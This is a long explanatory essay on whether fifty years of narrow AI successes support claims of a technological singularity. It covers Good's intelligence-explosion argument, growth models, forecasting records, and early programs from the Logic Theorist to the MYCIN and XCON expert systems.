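# Fifty years of narrow AI successes as evidence for a technological singularity

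## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history that machine intelligence would cause. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of the idea in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The field of artificial intelligence (AI) took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the time researchers met there again in July 2006, fifty years later, machines had proved theorems, beaten the world chess champion, driven across 132 miles of desert and translated Arabic into English.

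Kurzweil took such successes as signs that progress in machine intelligence was speeding up. According to Chao and Aggarwal's notes in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), he argued in a talk on 15 July 2006 that the power of information technology doubles every year and that AI had gone from a rarity to a fixture of the economy in fifteen years. In the talk's title, he predicted that AI would be able to pass the Turing test within a quarter of a century. A machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that November, he stood by his long-standing date of 2029, according to the transcript in KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006).

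The 2006 claim had two premises: machines had mastered one task after another for fifty years, and the computing power available to them had grown exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The conclusion was that machine intelligence was accelerating towards the human level and would soon pass it. Many engineers and most leading AI researchers rejected that conclusion. The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to "Friendly AI" for newcomers, contains a shorter version of the inference. It opens its account of the intelligence explosion with the remark that computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year, then turns to a theorem-proving program of 1956. Whether a list of that sort is evidence for an explosion depends on what the terms mean.

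### Narrow AI and general AI

Kurzweil called most of the AI of his day "narrow", meaning that each system was built for one kind of task and its ability did not carry over to others. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, give chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as typical fields, and grant that some of these programs are extremely good at their tasks. Their limits appear when the task changes slightly. A program that plays chess at grandmaster strength cannot play shogi, a related Japanese game, until a programmer gives it new rules and usually a new way of judging positions. A human chess master could take up shogi the same afternoon and use much of what they know from chess.

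General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks that people can. Kurzweil called much the same thing "strong AI". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport describes the aim as one system that does most or all of the narrow tasks "in a coordinated fashion", in contrast to chess programs that cannot solve algebra problems. Coordination is the demanding part, because a thousand narrow programs do not add up to general AI if a person still has to pick the right program and put the problem into a form it accepts. A list of a hundred mastered tasks therefore doesn't show whether one program can do them all or each task needs its own program.

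*Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), a sympathetic reply to Kurzweil's book, describes his scenario as one in which human-level AI arrives first through emulation of the human brain. He also counted ordinary AI research among the sources of what he called the templates of intelligence, but narrow programs served his argument more as a sign of the pace of progress than as parts of the eventual machine.

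### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute behind the Singularity Summits, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mashing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". For each idea he stated a modest core claim and a stronger one.

In the event-horizon sense, which goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the singularity is a limit on prediction. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and on this view the future becomes strange in a new way once something smarter takes over. The strong claim is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, just as one would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. Past AI successes hardly bear on this. At most they bear on whether smarter-than-human machines will come, not on how well anyone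 could foresee the world after them. The chess example also doesn't fully support the strong claim, since spectators who could not have named Deep Blue's next move could still have expected it to win.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace ahead. The strong version holds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that we can predict fairly precisely when AI will cross a given threshold. Because the claim is about the pace of progress, a record of AI successes can bear directly on it if the record includes dates and some measure of each success's size.

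The intelligence explosion argument is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass of uranium. If each improvement led to 0.9 others, a single improvement would bring about ten in all, counting itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10), and the process would die out. At 1.1 the sum has no limit. Successes at chess or driving don't change this average, and only successes at designing AI or the machines it runs on bear on it.

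Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another but the strong ones contradict one another. Extending the computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast 2099 is incompatible with both the event horizon, beyond which such forecasts are impossible, and the explosion, in which progress outpaces the old trend. So a smooth curve up to some date is weak support for an explosion, even where it is good support for Kurzweil's timetable.

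### Three kinds of growth

"Accelerating" is as slippery as "singularity". A quantity that doubles every year adds more each year than it did the year before, and in everyday speech that is acceleration. Its proportional growth, 100 per cent a year, never changes. The difference comes out in an equation that economists use for growth and that the philosopher Toby Ord applies to AI that improves AI (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses other letters):

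dx/dt = k·x^p

In the equation dx/dt = kx^p, x is some measure of ability, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, k sets the pace, and p sets how strongly the current level of ability feeds further growth. At p = 1, doubling x doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. With p between 0 and 1, x keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is superexponential. In this equation it is also hyperbolic, so x, starting from x₀, reaches infinity after x₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)) years, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

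Take x = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After two years the curves lie within about 3 per cent of one another. After five, if measurements can be off by a fifth in either direction, a reading of 1.8 fits all three. An analyst with real data has a harder task, because the starting level and k must also be estimated from the same few readings. According to Chao and Aggarwal's notes, Kurzweil told his 2006 audience that a straight line approximates an exponential only locally. An exponential also approximates a hyperbola only locally, so a short record can fit both.

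In the economic models that Ord reviews, AI does the research and x is its computational efficiency, so greater efficiency gives more research labour from the same computers. Doubling the labour yields less than double the results because researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect measured by an exponent λ, which is at most 1. A second exponent, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With the stock of computers fixed, p = 1 + λ − β, so growth runs away only if λ is larger than β, and a list of tasks that AI has mastered doesn't contain the value of either exponent.

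Ord also shows that superexponential growth need not end in a singularity. If the speed of growth is proportional to x·log(x), x eventually grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. The physical reason has to do with what he calls the generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. If each AI system needs a year to build a successor ten times as capable, the tenth successor is ten billion times as capable as the original, which is still finite. Reaching infinity at a finite date requires the generations to get shorter and shorter. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a fixed gain from each would make x infinite.

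Hardly anybody expects a real quantity to become infinite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which deals with the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, argues that only hyperbolic growth, of the patterns it discusses, has a true singularity, and that in finite systems frictions usually bend the curve into an S long before that point. The simplest S-curve comes from subtracting a term from the exponential growth equation: dx/dt = kx − kx²/K, where K is a ceiling. The extra term barely matters while x is small. With K = 100 and the same start as before, x reaches 1.64 after five years, against 1.65 without the ceiling. The S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling, around year 46, when the pure exponential would already have reached 99. Ord thinks the runaway curves are still useful, since a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may fit over a very large range of ability.

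The predicted date of one singularity, in world population, has already passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, with p at about 2 in the terms used above. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recounts that the curve reached infinity in 2026, and that the exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. World population is now a little over eight billion. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the gap between the curve and the real figures had been clear since the late 1970s. About four decades after the original paper, Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a curve of the same family and got 2052, give or take ten years,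 although population growth had peaked in 1970. Yakovenko confirms that the hyperbola described past growth, but expects population to peak around 2030 instead of going to infinity. Growth was superexponential for most of known history, yet the singularity dates extrapolated from it were a generation apart and wrong about the outcome.

AI measurements have raised the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its 2025 study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from the same data and put its steepest point in the past, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve fitted the data more closely than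 METR's exponential, but the comparison is loose because the two fits minimised different errors. The paper conceded that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". Later data ruled out that S-curve. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and progress had not levelled off. The new data do not undermine the paper's proof that several S-curves, one for each new technique, can multiply into something that looks exponential for as long as new techniques keep arriving. An exponential record may therefore reflect a run of separate breakthroughs, with no guarantee of another.

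### What a list of successes can prove

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer in 2006 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is accelerating and an 80 per cent chance that it is progressing steadily. The observer then learns that the list of tasks at which machines match people has grown since 1996. If the probability of that growth is 0.99 under acceleration and 0.95 under steady progress, the ratio is 1.04, and the observer's confidence in acceleration should rise from 20 per cent to 20.7. Even a slowdown would very probably lengthen the list, because a task that machines have mastered stays on it.

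Now suppose the observer had written down a set of goals in 1986, before anyone knew which would be reached, and finds that machines reached twice as many of them between 1996 and 2006 as in the decade before. If this has a probability of 0.6 under acceleration and 0.1 under steady progress, the ratio is six, and confidence rises from 20 per cent to 60. If the count had not doubled, the ratio would have been 0.4 to 0.9, and confidence would have dropped to 10 per cent. Fixing the goals beforehand matters because people who draw up a list afterwards choose things machines turned out to be able to do. Such lists leave out tasks like tying shoelaces, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said nobody could yet tell a machine to do, in a remark that opens the notes by Chao and Aggarwal.

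Kurzweil argued that a thin early record is compatible with exponential progress. In its early stages such progress "looks like nothing is happening", he said at MIT, according to the transcript KurzweilAI published. His example was the human genome project, which had read 1 per cent of the genome halfway through but finished on time because the data doubled every year. The arithmetic is sound, since seven doublings take 1 per cent past 100. A slow start is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth, but if early progress looks much the same under exponential and slower growth, it is weak evidence for exponential growth too. The genome project could also measure its progress as a percentage because the total was known, whereas nobody in 2006 knew how long a full list of human abilities would be, or which items on it were the hard ones.

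### Rising rate, transfer and feedback

The number of narrow AI successes is weaker evidence about a singularity than whether progress is speeding up, whether ability transfers between tasks, and whether AI helps improve AI.

The rate of progress is rising if the proportional growth of a measured ability is itself increasing. Testing this requires repeated measurements over several doublings, on a single scale with no ceiling. A test score cannot pass 100 per cent, so it flattens near the top whatever the underlying ability does. Progress is accelerating if each doubling time is shorter than the last by more than the measurement error, but not if doubling times are constant or lengthening. Kurzweil's headline figure, information technology that doubles every year, is a constant doubling time. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports that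 Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, raised this distinction at the 2007 Singularity Summit. He pointed out that world output had grown for a century at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year, which is exponential growth without acceleration. If ability speeds up only while spending on it multiplies, the speed-up will last only as long as spending keeps multiplying, so the measurements need to be accompanied by figures for computing power and researchers.

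Transfer is present if success on one task makes the same system, or its method, succeed on others. The relevant evidence is results on tasks for which a system's makers did not prepare it, or figures for the human labour that each new application of a method takes. A chess program that learned shogi from the rules alone would be modest evidence of transfer, and so would a method that engineers could carry from speech to vision with less work each time. If every success needs its own program, hand-written rules and expert advisers, there is no transfer, however many successes there are. A system that its makers trained on a thousand tasks shows transfer only if it also succeeds on tasks they held back from training.

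Feedback is present if AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Ord uses the idea broadly, for everything from a loop in which people still do nearly all the work to one in which AI does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains fizzle out. The relevant evidence is the share of research tasks that AI performs and how fast research goes with and without it. If the share rises and progress speeds up, feedback is present. If the share rises but progress does not speed up, something else is holding research back, perhaps computing time or slow testing, and the feedback loop is incomplete. Feedback also does not depend on transfer, since a system good only at AI research could in principle drive it. Ordinary tools make the share harder to interpret. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so the share has to be rising, not just above zero.

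## 1950–1973: the first programs and the first forecasts

The idea that a machine might make itself more intelligent came before any program that could be called intelligent. Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who proposed the conversation test, thought that a program able to pass it would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years, even if they threw nothing away. As a short cut, he proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it.

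Turing proposed that an experimenter build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, change something and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause would not have to wait for a helpful mutation. Part of the teaching would consist of rewards and punishments, signals that make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. Each signal could carry at most one yes or no, so the machine would also have to take instructions in some language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

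Turing also used a version of the chain-reaction analogy that Yudkowsky would later use. He wrote that an idea presented to most human minds produces on average less than one idea in reply, like a neutron entering a pile of uranium below critical size. A few minds are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical but did not answer. He described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

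The word "singularity" entered this history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing an "essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not mention machine intelligence, give a date or a measure, or make clear which of the two men chose the word. The remark combines accelerating change with the limit on prediction that Vinge later stressed, but offers evidence for neither.

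AI researchers considered self-improving machines from the start. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon listed seven topics for the 1956 workshop. The fifth was self-improvement, which they covered in three sentences. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some schemes for this existed, and that the question could probably be studied in the abstract. They did not describe any of the schemes.

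### Good's argument

I. J. Good supplied the reasoning that the proposal lacked. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

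The definition guarantees the first redesign but not the explosion, which also requires each improved machine to be able to find the next improvement. John Storrs Hall made a related point in *Self-improving AI* (2007), that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to improve itself without limit.

Good's other premise concerned how the first such machine would be built. In 1962 the scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the factor of two. In a 1962 paper he had placed the difficulty much lower, at matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Once that was done, spending many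 times as much could produce a machine with a baby's latent intelligence, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton.

Good's argument assumes that ability grows smoothly with money once the basic design is right, and no machine of the 1960s came close enough to a lizard's intelligence to test this. He did not base the argument on the successes of his day, though he valued chess programs because they shed light on the problem without being too difficult to write. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reinforcement and highly skilled with language, and this guess has proved more accurate than his dates.

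### How the first programs worked

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. They tested it on chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead derived logic from a few axioms. One of the program's methods was substitution. For example, substitution proves the theorem "if p implies not-p, then not-p" from the axiom "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". In *Principia*, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

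The program proved harder theorems, which took several steps, by working backwards. Given B to prove, it searched for an axiom or earlier theorem of the form "A implies B" and made A its new target. It set aside candidates whose shape differed too much from the target's. Such rules of thumb, called heuristics, save a great deal of searching but sometimes discard the answer. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the program as a case study in how it is possible to solve difficult problems.

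The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, and found one proof more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* identifies the theorem as 2.85. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected an article that listed the program as a co-author.

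The Logic Theorist could use theorems it had proved to prove others, but it could do nothing outside logic. Its inventors tried to separate the method from the subject in a successor, the General Problem Solver, which compared the current state of a problem with the goal and picked an action to reduce the difference. It solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but for each new puzzle a person had to write down the objects, the permitted actions and the differences each action would reduce. Looking back at attempts to build general problem-solvers, Hall found that the systems that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and that the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

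Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in a 1959 paper, belongs on the learning side. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found there. The score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures a feature of the board and each w is the weight the program gives it. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, let the program correct the weights itself. Suppose it scores the present position at 10, but looking ahead shows that good play from there leads to a position worth 14. The direct score was too low, so features that had counted in the program's favour should get more weight, and those that had counted against it less. Thousands of such corrections brought the direct scores closer to those found by looking ahead. Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces so that learning could not change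 the program's goal. One copy learned while playing against another whose weights stayed fixed, and when the learner won, the opponent took over its weights.

After eight to ten hours of play, Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat him. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong Connecticut player, though the world's best players beat it easily. Of all the early programs, it came closest to improving itself. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that proved useless. It could improve its weights and its choice of features, but it could not invent new features or change its learning procedure. The weights were useless in any other game, but in the 1980s researchers returned to the idea of learning from the difference between an earlier and a later estimate.

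In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network. Light-sensitive cells sent signals through weighted connections to a unit that output "yes" if the weighted total passed a threshold and "no" otherwise. The learning rule changed the weights only after a wrong output, raising those of the active connections if the output should have been "yes" and lowering them if it should have been "no". Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, the rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections.

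The same rule could learn to tell letters apart or squares from circles, and the experimenter had only to change the examples. What it had learned about one pair of shapes was of no use for the next, so the training began again. Some simple tasks were also impossible for a perceptron. One with two inputs, for example, cannot answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is on. With neither on, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so the threshold t must be at least 0. With one on, the answer must be "yes", so each weight must exceed t. Together the weights then exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the machine also answers "yes" when both inputs are on. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general results of this sort in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. An extra layer of units removes the obstacle, but nobody at the time had a good way of training one, and funding for neural networks dwindled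 to almost nothing.

### The forecasts

On 14 November 1957, when the Logic Theorist was about a year old, Simon told an audience of operations researchers that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He added that the range of problems they could handle would, "in a visible future", match the range open to the human mind. He and Newell published the text in early 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. The chess forecast came true about thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

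In his most quoted sentence, Simon wrote that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man ...". The sentence is usually dated to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser points out that the passage is about economics. Simon expected people to keep jobs because they would have a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, but he still predicted that machines would be technically capable of all human work.

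| Made | By | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Simon and Newell | chess champion, new theorem, music, psychology | 1967–68 |
| 1959 | Good | a "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, times or divided by 1.5 | 1972–89 |
| 1960 | Simon | machines capable of any human work | 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | by 2000 |
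| 1967 | Minsky | problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take 10 years |

In 1959 Good's central guess was twenty years away, and in 1970 it was twenty-four years away. A forecaster who believed that progress was speeding up, and who was learning from it, should have predicted a shorter wait the second time.

Early AI researchers connected theorem-proving and chess to general intelligence because they believed that success at one such task would carry over to others. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, according to which the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were convinced that whoever understood the essence of great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. If they were right, one narrow success would be strong evidence of progress toward general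 intelligence. They had not tested this belief, and the programs they built gave it little support.

The hype attributed to early AI research comes partly from retelling. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied having said it. Others in the field were cautious. When Minsky bet at a 1961 panel that an IBM 704 could, with the right program, read print faster than a person, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would "live so long". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27 per cent expected human-level systems within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty, and 42 per cent in more than fifty.

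### The first step and the rest of the path

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation at MIT, called the optimists' inference the fallacy of the successful first step. He drew his example from that field, where early programs translated selected sentences tolerably well, and larger dictionaries and better grammars seemed enough to complete the task. In 1960 he offered the counter-example of a child who finds his toy box "in the pen". A translator has to know that the pen is an enclosure for children, since a box does not fit inside a writing instrument, and no dictionary or grammar contains that fact. The rest of the task was therefore different in kind from the part already done. Six years later an official American review found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government stopped funding the work.

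Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, extended the objection to the whole of AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Alchemists had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, then spent centuries trying to turn it into gold. Dreyfus saw the same pattern of quick early success and unexpected difficulty in game playing, theorem-proving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought the programs stalled because step-by-step rules don't capture how people tolerate ambiguity, take in context without attending to it, and recognise objects by processes they are not aware of. His brother Stuart, an engineer, later compared the optimists to someone who counts the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards landing on the moon.

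The objection concerns whether the remaining difficulties resemble those already overcome, so more successes of the same kind don't answer it. If they do, each success brings the goal nearer, but otherwise a long run of successes can leave it almost as far away as before. An observer can find out whether the difficulties are similar only by trying tasks closer to the goal or by having some theory of what those tasks require.

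Papert replied for the AI researchers in a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Much of the memo is abuse, but several of its arguments are good. Dreyfus claimed that AI was stagnating but didn't say how he measured progress. He also relied on old papers. He wrote about chess programs as though nothing had happened since 1960, when a child beat one that still had bugs, but a newer program beat Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press. Papert added that a maturing science looks stagnant to amateurs, who see finished machines and miss the technical problems being solved. His example was aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes but the engineers working on supersonic airliners could neither build nor fly one.

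Papert's strongest criticism was that Dreyfus mistook the failure of one method for the impossibility of the task. When Dreyfus discussed how long a computer takes to find an item in a long list, he considered only checking every item in turn, which can take a million checks for a million items. If the list is sorted, a program can check the middle item, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat, which takes at most twenty checks. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without considering what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

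Papert was right about impossibility. His evidence against stagnation was weaker, because he claimed only "steady progress", and steady progress at chess shows progress only at chess. Neither he nor Dreyfus argued that the pace was rising. A year later, in *Perceptrons*, Papert and Minsky exactly defined one class of machines and proved what it could not compute, which was the kind of work Papert had faulted Dreyfus for not doing.

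### Combinatorial explosion

The rapid growth in the number of possible action sequences explains much of the stalling. If a program looking for a proof has ten possible actions at every step, there are 10 sequences of one step, 100 of two and 1,000 of three. Even if a good heuristic rules out eight of the ten actions each time, the number of sequences still doubles with every step.

| Length of proof | 10 options per step | 2 options per step |
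|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1,000 | 8 |
| 10 steps | 10 billion | 1,024 |
| 30 steps | 10³⁰ | 1.1 billion |
| 60 steps | 10⁶⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million sequences a second, the program with the heuristic can try every ten-step proof in a thousandth of a second, while the other takes nearly three hours. But the faster program needs 18 minutes for thirty steps and more than 36,000 years for sixty. This growth in the number of combinations is called the combinatorial explosion, and it means that what looks like a breakthrough in a small demonstration is a poor guide to performance on a large problem.

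The answer to Papert's question about bigger computers is that a machine a million times as fast can search twenty steps further when each step has two options, and only six steps further when each has ten. Each doubling of computing power adds one step in the first case and less than a third of a step in the second. For a program that works by this kind of search, exponential growth in computing power therefore produces only linear growth in the length of the problems it can solve. Better heuristics help far more than faster machines, but the heuristics of the period were specific to their subject.

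In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, published an assessment of AI research that Britain's Science Research Council had requested. His central argument was that the combinatorial explosion had caused programs that did well in small artificial worlds to fail on realistic problems. He held that the best programs owed their success to detailed knowledge people had built in about one particular task. If so, success at one task would not readily transfer to another, because the knowledge that limits the explosion in chess, for example, is knowledge about chess.

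AI's founders already knew about the problem. McCarthy and colleagues had written in 1955 that trying all possible answers in order was inefficient, and the Logic Theorist used heuristics to try to avoid this. Lighthill argued that such attempts had not solved the problem in general. His report led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Histories of the field differ over whether a general slump followed, and Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote one of them, dates a boom from about 1975.

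### Why the forecasts failed

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh judged the Dartmouth proposal by what its authors could have known. They found it careful, well organised and written by the best experts available, but wildly wrong. The proposers had a record of making simple models of complicated problems and building on those models, and language and abstraction seemed open to the same approach. Computers could already do difficult mathematics, so it was natural to suppose that things every child can do would be easier. They turned out to be harder, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

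The Dartmouth proposal granted that computers might be too small but named the lack of good programs as the major obstacle. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, less than 1/13,000 of the billion digits Turing had estimated a machine would need. Anyone who expected such machines to think had to believe that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thought.

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and judge him often right for the right reasons, above all about ambiguity in language. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors but came to think the 1965 critique was largely correct about the methods of the time, though he notes that he read it knowing how the next fifty years turned out. Dreyfus erred in extrapolating from those methods. He wrote that the field might be near its limit and that nothing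 could then be done directly towards intelligent machines, and he looked to non-digital devices in the long run. Digital computers have since overcome the difficulties he named, using methods that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

Claude Shannon judged the field's prospects better than either camp. In 1961 he observed that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and suggested that these might need a machine whose components work together in large groups, with no describable job for any single component. Two years later he noted that the neural networks of the day had a few thousand units, while the brain has billions. He expected nothing spectacular from these networks for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, but he predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the same period.

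## 1974–2005: expert systems, self-improving programs and chess

The advances in heuristic programming that Shannon had predicted came in the 1970s, when programmers got around the combinatorial explosion by writing so many rules about one subject that the program seldom had to search. These programs were called expert systems. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote as R1, worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

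### How MYCIN and XCON applied their rules

MYCIN worked backwards, as the Logic Theorist had. To choose a drug it needed to identify the microbe, so it collected the rules that could do so and checked their conditions, each of which became a new goal. When no rule could settle a condition, the program asked the doctor. Under one rule in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the MYCIN researchers, a microbe is probably a bacteroides if it came from the blood, grows without oxygen, is a gram-negative rod and entered the body through the gut. The person who typed in the rule gave this conclusion a certainty of 0.9. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second moved the certainty part of the remaining way to 1. Certainties of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, combined to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

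Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, before anyone had identified the microbe. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the cases. Five infectious-disease specialists from the Stanford faculty, three less senior people and MYCIN each prescribed treatment, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then judged all hundred prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's. The faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent, with individual scores between 42.5 and 62.5, and a medical student scored 30.

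MYCIN beat the best of the specialists by two judgements out of 80, so the test shows only that it performed as well as they did. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, four would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected it. The test used ten cases, which Yu and colleagues admitted was a small sample. The program also worked from written summaries, so people had already examined the patients and decided which findings to record. Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely.

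XCON worked forwards from a description of the customer's order and the half-finished layout, which it held in working memory. On each cycle it compared its rules with that description, applied one that matched, and started again with the changed description. If two rules matched, it preferred the one with more specific conditions. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) includes a rule for a disk drive with two ports. If two suitable controllers are free, the program connects the drive to both.

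An average order had about 90 components and took XCON 1,056 rule applications. According to McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, about three different steps were possible at each point, which gives about 10⁴⁷⁷ paths for a thousand steps. XCON almost always followed just one path, because its rules contained enough information to pick an acceptable step each time. This was the strongest evidence yet against Lighthill's complaint about combinatorial explosion, though it also supported his point that success depended on detailed knowledge of a single task.

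McDermott's prototype had about 250 rules, took one person three months to build and handled simple orders correctly. He guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules tripled over the next five months. He remarked that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The prototype illustrates Bar-Hillel's fallacy of the successful first step, since it seemed closer to complete than it was, with only about a third of the later number of rules.

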